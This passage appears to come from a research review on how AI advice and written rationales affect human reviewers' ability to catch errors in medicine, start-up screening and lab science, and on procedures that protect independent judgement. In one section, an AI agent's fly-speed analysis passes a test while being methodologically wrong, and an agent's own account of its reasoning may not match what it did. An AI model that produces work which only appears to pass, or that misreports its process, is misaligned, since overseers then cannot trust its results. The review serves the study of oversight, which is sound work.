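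The newer version also examines "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation, and concludes that rationales suppress them. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the paper, adds that the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of four experts. With rationales, evaluators advanced fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but also rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced.

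When one kind of error becomes rarer and the other more common, the most likely explanation is a shift in the evaluators' criterion. They may have judged the proposals' quality about as well as before but become more willing to reject them on the AI's word. Wright quotes a different explanation from the paper, that rationales work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* interprets its eye-tracking results the same way, although three of its participants missed the explanations entirely. Both explanations could be true, since someone who stops checking has less reason to disagree with the AI.

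### Gut instinct in a poor environment

Start-up screening is a doubtful setting for expert intuition, which needs stable cues and prompt feedback. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a creative idea is often hard to measure even after someone has implemented it. Screeners also seldom learn what became of the proposals they rejected, the same problem Hogarth's personnel manager has with rejected job applicants.

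The measure of quality has a similar weakness. It is based on the opinions of external judges and a panel of four experts, not on whether the ventures later succeeded. A "good proposal wrongly rejected" is therefore one on which an evaluator and the panel disagreed. The panel may well have been right more often, since its members looked at the proposals in more depth, but success in this field was hard for them to predict too.

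The gut instinct in this experiment also doesn't look much like the recognition of learned patterns. Without AI, evaluators passed 76% of the proposals that GPT-4 recommended rejecting on judgement criteria. In interviews, screeners said that people often give an entrant the benefit of the doubt when there is no clear reason for rejection. That policy may be too lenient for MIT Solve, whose first screening has to remove about half of the proposals. The experiment provides good evidence that a written rationale can displace a person's own judgement, but very little evidence that the judgement was skilled.

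### Skin diseases

Dermatology offers better conditions for learning. Rashes and moles have visible features, and lab tests or the course of the disease can confirm many diagnoses. However, a family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist may never hear the result.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for six years on average. Everyone looked at 12 photographs and received an AI's diagnosis and confidence level. All but one group also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or reasons written by a language model.

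The lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Without the AI's advice, they were right 69.7% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw it.

| Shown to lay people | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
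| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons produced the largest gain and the largest loss. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If *w* is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, the two balance when

4.8 × (1 − w) = 6.5 × w

which gives a *w* of about 42%. For any AI tool better than that, written reasons would raise lay people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching the tool's errors.

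The reasons seldom included signs that weren't there. More often they were vague criteria that the photograph only partly met. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model that had to justify the diagnosis wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader can confirm this by looking at the mole, because few moles are perfectly symmetrical.

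Similar images slightly increased overreliance in the dermatology experiment, whereas similar past cases reduced it in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues. The past cases revealed the correct answers, while every image in the dermatology experiment carried the diagnosis the AI proposed. The benefit in the earlier study may therefore have come from seeing evidence against the AI rather than from seeing similar examples.

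### Physicians who resisted bad advice

The physicians had a much harder task. They had to type up to three diagnoses for a photograph that could show any of 34 conditions, without the patient's history. The AI was wrong in about two or three of the 12 cases. Unaided, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, and this rose by 21.5 points with the AI's help. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

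That may be true, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because the physicians were right in only 11.5% of cases and so couldn't lose more than 11.5 points. The lay people had 70 to lose. The physicians also resisted much of the good advice, so they may have looked resilient to bad advice because they were slow to adopt any. The AI was right in about 80% of cases, yet with its help they put the correct diagnosis first in only about 33% and listed it among their three in about 60%.

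Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students, who followed the AI more than the physicians did whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that experience protects, because everyone faced the same difficulty. Part of the comparison, however, depends on a label with a flaw in it. The researchers called participants deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. Suppose a physician ignored the AI completely and got 11.5% of cases right by their own judgement. With an average of 2.5 wrong suggestions, the chance of getting none of those cases right would be roughly

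0.885^2.5 ≈ 0.74

so about three in four such physicians would count as deferential without having deferred to anything. A lay person who ignored the AI would have about a 9% chance of earning the label. The flaw also makes it unsurprising that the "deferential" physicians had performed worse than their colleagues before they saw any advice.

The physicians' results with written reasons don't fit the suppression claim. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and by 25.8 with the AI's diagnosis alone, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, the reasons made them more reluctant to follow the AI. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better with written reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians distrust a language model's prose and so think harder about it.

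The researchers also looked for images on which humans most clearly outperformed the AI, and found that the AI struggled with atypical symptoms and unexpected features. Human overseers need to catch anomalies like these, so the finding suggests what people may contribute when the AI fails. But the researchers chose the examples by looking through the results, and they didn't ask the physicians whether they could name the feature that had put them on the right track.

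### Who decides first

Half the participants in both dermatology experiments made a diagnosis first and then saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the photograph and the advice together, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. According to the paper's abstract, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong.

The statistical tests support a weaker conclusion. After both rounds, accuracy was about the same whether or not the AI came first, both among lay people (p = 0.65) and among physicians (p = 0.57). The share of lay people who counted as deferential was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but this was not statistically significant once the researchers had allowed for other differences. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group with written reasons. But the 153 physicians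 were spread over eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 people in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four physicians. The flaw in the "deferential" label also affects these results.

These results are in the direction the frame mechanism predicts. Hiding the advice afterwards doesn't remove the frame, because the person remembers it. Asking for a first impression takes little effort, so a suggestive result may be enough to justify trying it, but these experiments haven't shown that it prevents errors.

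### True reasons for wrong advice

An earlier experiment on chest X-rays gave participants a task much more like oversight. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases. Each participant judged 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with written reasons and 20 with both.

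The AI had learned to write its reasons from real radiology reports, so they read as a radiologist's notes would. Three experienced radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. This allowed Kayser and colleagues to examine four situations:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Revealing | Confusing |
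| Explanation mostly correct | Misleading | Convincing |

In one revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and its poor explanation helped clinicians spot the mistake. In one misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs but described the image well, and participants tended to accept the diagnosis.

Written reasons did the most harm in misleading cases. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI's wrong suggestion when they had read comparatively good reasons than when they had seen no explanation. Accurate feature lists did similar harm in the experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi and colleagues. Checking each statement in a bad rationale would be a weak defence, because a doctor would find most of the statements correct even in a misleading case.

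When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with written reasons than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than with both. Over the whole set of images, though, accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. Participants agreed with the AI in 67.3% of cases when they read its reasons and in 63.8% on average with the other explanations, so they accepted more good and bad advice alike. This again looks more like a change of criterion than a loss of sensitivity.

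Adding the heatmap to the text seems to have helped people use both. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, participants who saw both were right 6.3 points more often than those who saw no explanation. A heatmap directs the reader back to the X-ray, where they can check a written claim about the left lung against the image. But participants ranked written reasons first and heatmaps alone last, and they believed the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written reasons, although the two gave equally accurate advice.

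Participants also took longer with written reasons, spending 42.8 seconds on an image compared with 36.0 seconds without any explanation. Faster decisions therefore can't explain why they agreed with the AI more and were less accurate when its suggestions were wrong.

Explanations don't always cause this harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment showed no harm. Part of the contrast with the X-ray readers may come from their different tasks. The physicians had to produce their own diagnosis, so accepting the AI's idea took a deliberate step, while the X-ray readers only had to say whether the AI's idea was right. The X-ray readers were also good enough at the task for their performance to drop.

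### A more realistic test

All of these experiments simplified the work, and research on fraud shows that this can affect the results. In one experiment, professional fraud analysts judged transactions more accurately when they saw a model's score with an explanation than when they saw the score alone. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) extended that experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, using a set-up closer to the analysts' normal work, and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

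Simplifying how performance is measured can make an experiment misleading. Plain accuracy gives a mistake over a ten-dollar purchase the same weight as one over a ten-thousand-dollar purchase, which no bank would do. An explanation that mostly helps with small, clear-cut cases can therefore look valuable in an experiment but help little in practice. The explanations in these two studies pointed out influential features and didn't argue in sentences, so the studies can't show how a written rationale would affect a fraud analyst. The medical experiments also simplify the work, so their results may mislead too. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and any of these could expose an error that a photograph and a paragraph don't reveal.

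### Noticing an error and acting on it

A reviewer can notice an error and still leave the output as it is. The experiments on proposals, skin and X-rays recorded what people decided, but not whether they had doubts they chose not to act on.

A July 2026 experiment with experts on teaching videos suggests that this gap can be wide. The experts caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted, with a false alarm rate of 10%, but they revised few ratings afterwards. These rates correspond to a d' of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so the experts could tell errors from sound material moderately well, but they needed a good deal of evidence before they flagged anything and apparently more before they changed a rating.

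An expert can have good grounds for leaving a rating alone, since it may be correct even though one of the reasons for it is wrong. A radiologist, for example, may agree that a scan shows no bleed while disputing a remark about the skull. In other cases the expert may doubt that the error is serious enough to change the rating, or may not want to defend a different one. The Flemish doctors who didn't act on their gut feelings showed a similar reluctance with no AI involved.

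People can correct far fewer errors than they notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers notice 44 of 100 errors but correct only 11. The catch rate would be 44% in a test that counts flags and 11% in one that counts changed decisions. An organisation that wants to improve the result needs to know both figures, because training reviewers to notice more errors would do little if they already leave most of the ones they notice uncorrected.

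This affects how to interpret the lost overrides at MIT Solve. The evaluators who went along with a mistaken rejection may have found the rationale convincing. Or they may have kept their doubts but decided, under time pressure, that they had no argument against 200 words of reasons. The evaluators rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5, but someone can be unsure about a proposal without suspecting that the AI has made a mistake. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require ratings of how suspicious the AI's advice looked.

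### Bad advice, reasons and tacit knowledge

Some research that people cite against rationales doesn't test them. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians trained in using AI either sound or flawed advice from a language model. Those with sound advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. The 11.6-point gap shows that wrong advice can mislead physicians even after such training, but no group received the same wrong diagnoses without rationales, so the study can't show that the rationales misled them.

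The proposal, dermatology and X-ray experiments isolate the effect of the rationale because each included participants who saw only the AI's verdict. Their results differ. At MIT Solve, seeing the AI's reasons made evaluators follow more of its rejections. Reasons also made X-ray readers accept more wrong suggestions when the reasons were largely correct, but they had no measurable effect on the error rate of primary care physicians in the dermatology experiment. The X-ray result deserves the most weight for oversight because its participants judged an AI's claim against evidence they could see, in a field where experience can teach people what to look for, and were competent enough for a harmful effect to show.

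None of the experiments measured tacit detection. The X-ray experiment came closest, because participants could reject a suggestion without explaining why, so a correct hunch counted as a catch. Its misleading cases also resemble the hardest case for a reviewer, in which the written reasons are true but the verdict is wrong. But Kayser and colleagues didn't ask people who rejected a suggestion whether they could say what had troubled them, so the results don't distinguish participants who remembered a textbook sign of pneumonia from those who only felt that the lung looked wrong.

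The researchers also deliberately excluded specialist radiologists, because they wanted participants who knew enough to judge the AI's advice but were still likely to use it. Specialists, who have read tens of thousands of films, are the most likely to notice something they can't put into words. They might disregard the AI's written reasons, as the physicians seemed to, or they might lose more than the 85 participants did, because a larger part of their skill is something a written explanation can't cover.

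## Detection when failures are rare and AI is used for years

Experimenters make an AI wrong often because they need enough errors to count. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases in the chest X-ray experiment and 50% in the exam-problem experiment. A working tool may fail once in a thousand cases, and people may review its output for years. Both the rarity of failures and the length of use could make people more likely to miss a failure, with or without a rationale.

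### Looking for rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. The share of targets they missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect (prevalence is the medical term for base rate). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

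Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them showing cancer, into an urban hospital's screening workload. About 0.3% of the hospital's usual cases had cancer, and the test cases raised this to about 1%. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing anything unusual. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

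The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. Software had also marked suspicious areas on the images, but this did not prevent the misses.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought they were reading real patients' scans. But a false alarm in the clinic also frightens a real woman and sends her for more tests, which doesn't happen in the laboratory. That may explain some of the extra caution about flagging. The researchers couldn't rule this out by making cancer more common in the clinic, because radiologists would notice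 at once if even a tenth of their screening patients had it.

### Criterion or sensitivity

The published rates are enough to calculate d' and the criterion for each setting.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy cases flagged | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.28 |

The criterion was 0.44 higher in the clinic, which is hard to attribute to chance. The lower d' could easily be due to chance, because the clinic supplied only one reading of each case. Laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues cite, also suggests that prevalence affects the criterion. In that work, changing the prevalence changed radiologists' confidence ratings but not how well they separated diseased from healthy cases overall.

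For comparison, explanations and uncertainty cues in Benk and Miller's experiment moved people's criterion 0.15 further towards the AI's answer than a bare recommendation did. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but rarity may well matter more than explanations. Their effects could also add up. If reading an explanation raised the clinic radiologists' criterion by another 0.15, their catch rate would fall from 70% to about 65%.

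Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that people also seem to stop searching sooner when targets are rare and they haven't found any. This is harder to defend than a stricter criterion. A reviewer who stops before reaching the odd part of a scan has no evidence about it, and telling them to flag more cases won't provide any.

It is unclear how much of the effect comes from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct when given the chance. But Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and forcing people to respond more slowly did not help. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would.

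Each kind of failure can also be much rarer than failures overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point out that about 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it, a distortion in the breast tissue's structure, appears in fewer than 0.05%. They studied players of a mobile game about airport security. The game supplied about 200 million searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players adjusted to how often each item turned up and gave low priority to those that hardly ever did. If an AI tool failed in 1% of cases, in 20 equally common ways, its reviewer would encounter each kind of failure once in 2,000 cases on average.

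None of these studies measured how well people notice kinds of failure that nobody has described, which a radiologist has to do when a tool reports "no bleed". The game players and baggage screeners knew what they were looking for.

### Waiting for a single failure

Aviation researchers have studied a situation closer to oversight, in which a machine does the work and a person watches for failures. In an influential 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was much worse than the other group at detecting failures. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or varied.

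Those participants still saw repeated failures. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, included only one in a 30-minute session. Some people had to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while they watched the automation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who watched only the automated engine display caught it equally well early and late.

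An experiment with one failure per person can't separate a stricter criterion for reporting failures from lower sensitivity to them. It does suggest that workload has a large effect on detection, so a radiologist who checks an AI tool between phone calls and other reports would be more likely to miss a failure. Reading a long rationale might itself be a competing task, although neither experiment tested anything like that.

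### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI help can improve detection when targets are rare comes from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas.

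Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening (p = 0.031). The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. These rates give a d' of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it, so the improvement didn't come only from flagging more readily.

The advantage looks smaller for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Based on the published rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise, though finding them early may still have helped the women.

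The trial is strong evidence against the idea that AI advice must make screening worse when failures are rare. In this programme, any harm the tool did to radiologists' own vigilance was smaller than its benefit. But the percentages measure radiologists and software together, so they can hide a loss in the cases where the software was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software flags 75 of 100 cancers. Without it, radiologists find 59 of those 75 and 15 of the other 25, or 74 in total. With it, they find 73 of the 75 but only 8 of the other 25, or 81 in total. Overall detection improves, but radiologists find just over half as many of the cancers the software misses.

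The trial also doesn't show what effect a written rationale would have. A score gives only a verdict, and a mark directs the radiologist back to the image. Neither includes an argument that a healthy-looking scan is healthy. Testing rationales would require a third group of women, whose radiologists saw the software's reasons along with the same scores and marks. The trial would also have to report results separately for cancers with low scores.

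### Suppression and disuse

If a rationale suppresses a reviewer's judgement only while it is on the screen, hiding it should restore that judgement. A reviewer who has lost skill through disuse, however, would do worse even with the AI switched off and would need practice to recover.

Researchers could measure both suppression and disuse by testing the same reviewers with a rationale, with verdict-only advice and with no AI, once at the start and again after a year. Suppression would appear on the first day as a lower catch rate with the rationale than with the verdict alone. Disuse would appear as a fall over the year in the reviewers' catch rate without AI, compared with colleagues who had never used it.

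Reviewers can lose skill through disuse even when an AI gives no rationale, because they may stop searching if its verdicts are usually right. A rationale could speed up this loss by sparing the reviewer the work of interpreting a case, or slow it down by pointing out features that the reviewer then learns to look for. The main studies of disuse don't show which happens, because they concern a tool that gives no reasons.

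### Colonoscopy after months with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the video as the doctor watches. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a tool at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

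The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of about 28 years. The table shows how often they found at least one adenoma.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points without AI is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas, so these percentages aren't catch rates. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per patient stayed the same.

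In the last row of the table, detection with AI was slightly lower than the doctors had managed alone a few months earlier. A previous randomised trial had found that this tool raised detection by about a fifth, so detection with AI should have been about 34% if the doctors and patients were the same as before. The doctors may have become careless even with the AI on, for instance by showing the camera less of the bowel wall, or something else may have changed at the four centres.

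Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may explain the decline (quoted in Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the change in numbers and that they lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

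Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck, as the researchers acknowledge. Budzyń and colleagues speculate that doctors in earlier randomised trials did worse without AI because they had grown used to it, which would have made AI look more helpful than it was.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose a skill practised for decades, and the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks could develop quickly, and might disappear just as fast.

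In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for example to showing more of the bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that staff need when the AI is absent or misleading. Oversight depends on those abilities, because the reviewer's job is to catch a misleading AI. In reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and ask for randomised trials.

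*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, followed one centre for three years, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. Detection without AI held steady. Like the Polish study, this study was observational, and improvement in the doctors' skills could have hidden a loss caused by AI. But it ran for much longer and divided patients equally between rooms with and without AI in the same period, so a sudden change in the patients is less likely to have distorted its results. On the colonoscopy evidence, lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors is possible but far from established.

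### Scientists checking agents

AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, give reviewers more to check than a mark on a video does. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research tasks.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The agent's averages fell within the permitted range, so the test counted them as correct. When the scientists reviewed the agent's work, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

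The final numbers looked normal, so an expert who saw only the answer would have had no reason for unease. The failure was visible in the steps. But the scientists needed a record of what the agent had done, which can differ from the reasons it gives. Passi and Singh consider an agent's own account of its reasoning a poor substitute for such a record. However, records can take a long time to read. In another study they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

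For a second task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher checked this kind of analysis by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has already gone wrong. This quick visual check depends on knowing how flies walk and doesn't involve the agent's reasons. But the researcher could explain it in a sentence, so it isn't tacit knowledge.

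The same plot would not expose another error the researcher described. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one, and an agent that confuses the two conventions shifts every label by a frame. The graph still looks right because the legs still alternate. To find the error, somebody has to check the step where the data pass from one program to the other.

These cases show that some failures are visible only in the subject matter and others only in the procedure, but not how often scientists catch either kind. The team was also looking for agents' errors, which is different from approving the thousandth routine analysis of the year. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. The aviation experiments support this, but Passi and Singh didn't measure complacency in the laboratory or follow anyone's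 skill over time.

### Where new experts come from

The scientists who knew how a fly walks hadn't learned it by reviewing agents. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) worry that AI will remove the junior work through which people acquire such knowledge. They rely on Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model of skill, in which beginners follow explicit rules, as a new nurse follows a checklist. With experience, they notice patterns, then choose their own plans and care how these turn out, and eventually see what to do without deliberating.

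AI lets beginners produce expert-level work without going through these stages, so they may have to supervise work they couldn't do themselves. Rousse and Scapini conclude that the ability to direct and judge AI, which they call orchestration, is fragile because the systems that make it necessary may also remove the apprenticeships that produce it. Their argument is philosophical, with illustrative cases, and they don't measure how well people trained without such apprenticeships detect errors.

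Over years of AI use, detection depends heavily on whether people can build skill by checking an AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. A trainee who reviews AI output might see many more cases in a year than one who handles each case from the start. The psychologist Fernand Gobet, a critic of the Dreyfus model, explains expertise by stored patterns and search through possible moves. If he is right, seeing many cases and promptly learning the correct answers might build much of the skill, as 40 minutes of sorting photographs did for the students who learned to recognise mushrooms. If the Dreyfus brothers are right that learners must choose a course of action and feel responsible for the result, reviewing will teach less, because the AI has already chosen. Under either theory, ordinary review teaches less than it could because reviewers rarely learn which of their approvals were mistakes.

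A study like the Polish one could not detect this kind of loss, because it compared doctors with their own earlier results. A radiologist who has used an AI tool since the start of training has no earlier results without it. Researchers would have to compare people who trained with AI to people who trained without it, and test both groups with the AI switched off.

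## Review procedures that protect independent judgement

A hospital can protect a radiologist's own impression before the AI's answer appears, or make it easier to act on a doubt afterwards. Every method takes time, adds false alarms or gives up some of the benefit of good advice.

### Judging the case first

In the most direct procedure, the radiologist looks at the scan and records "bleed" or "no bleed" before seeing the tool's verdict or its five steps. This targets the frame mechanism, because the radiologist has already interpreted the scan by the time they see the AI's account.

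Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately before or after seeing an AI's rating. The 150 online participants in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Half saw a fictitious AI's rating before judging, and the others judged first. In the last case, the AI's rating contradicted the witnesses. The table shows how many participants judged that case correctly.

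| | AI's rating first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Judging without the AI's rating on screen | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Responding to the AI's wrong rating on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who judged first did far better until they saw the AI's wrong rating. After that, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Few people adopted the wrong rating. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 finally agreed with the AI and 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". The bad advice seems to have made them hedge. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Only about 30% of each group were right about all three misleading cases after seeing the AI's ratings.

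A first judgement therefore gives little protection if the reviewer can freely revise it. Agudo and colleagues suggest having a third party settle disagreements between the person and the AI. The hospital would then keep the radiologist's original finding of "bleed" on record and send the scan to a colleague, even if the radiologist changed their mind after reading the AI's reasons.

Order may matter particularly for written AI output. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI's summary of product reviews influenced shoppers more when they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either order. The dermatology experiment also suggested, though not conclusively, that the AI did more harm when it came first.

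The form on which reviewers record a first judgement should let them answer "unsure". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people working alone often declined to answer, but almost nobody did once they could consult an AI. A radiologist who feels vaguely uneasy may be undecided in the same way, and the hospital would lose that information if it asked only after the AI had answered.

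### Whether people cling to a first view

Experts who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's may defend what they wrote down. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found some evidence of this among 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's estimates from the start. The other eight recorded their own judgements first, and after seeing the AI's estimates they changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They were also less likely than the first group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

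But only about half of the findings the AI flagged were really there, so some of this stubbornness was justified. As expected, the radiologists who judged first also agreed with the AI less often. When it flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. On the findings easiest to verify, they were right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these last differences could be due to chance. Judging first took no extra time, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups.

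Other clinicians have changed their minds readily. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing an AI's suggestions, then accepted 79% of the suggestions that differed from their own diagnoses. This mostly helped, correcting 384 errors and spoiling 46 correct answers. However, the published counts imply that when the AI contradicted a clinician who was right, the clinician ended up with a wrong diagnosis at least 28% of the time. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) fell between the extremes. Their final estimates were roughly halfway between their independent estimates and the AI's, whether or not moving towards the AI made them more accurate.

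Judging first therefore doesn't always make experts cling to their initial judgement. Whether they do may depend on how much work a revision takes. The veterinary radiologists would have had to go back through 33 findings, while the ear specialists had one diagnosis to reconsider.

When the AI is very good, judging first can also mean using it less well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which isn't a significant difference. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so the trial included little bad advice that judging first could have guarded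 against.

In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI's chat window, and the AI was supposed to ignore them when it made its own list of diagnoses. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. Agreement from an AI that has seen the physician's answer is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is right. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to hide the radiologist's answer from the tool as well as the tool's answer from the radiologist.

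### Reasons on request or after a delay

Another approach is to hold back the AI's output until the reviewer asks for it or has had time to think. This lets the reviewer examine the case first and may stop a fluent rationale from raising their confidence before they have formed a view.

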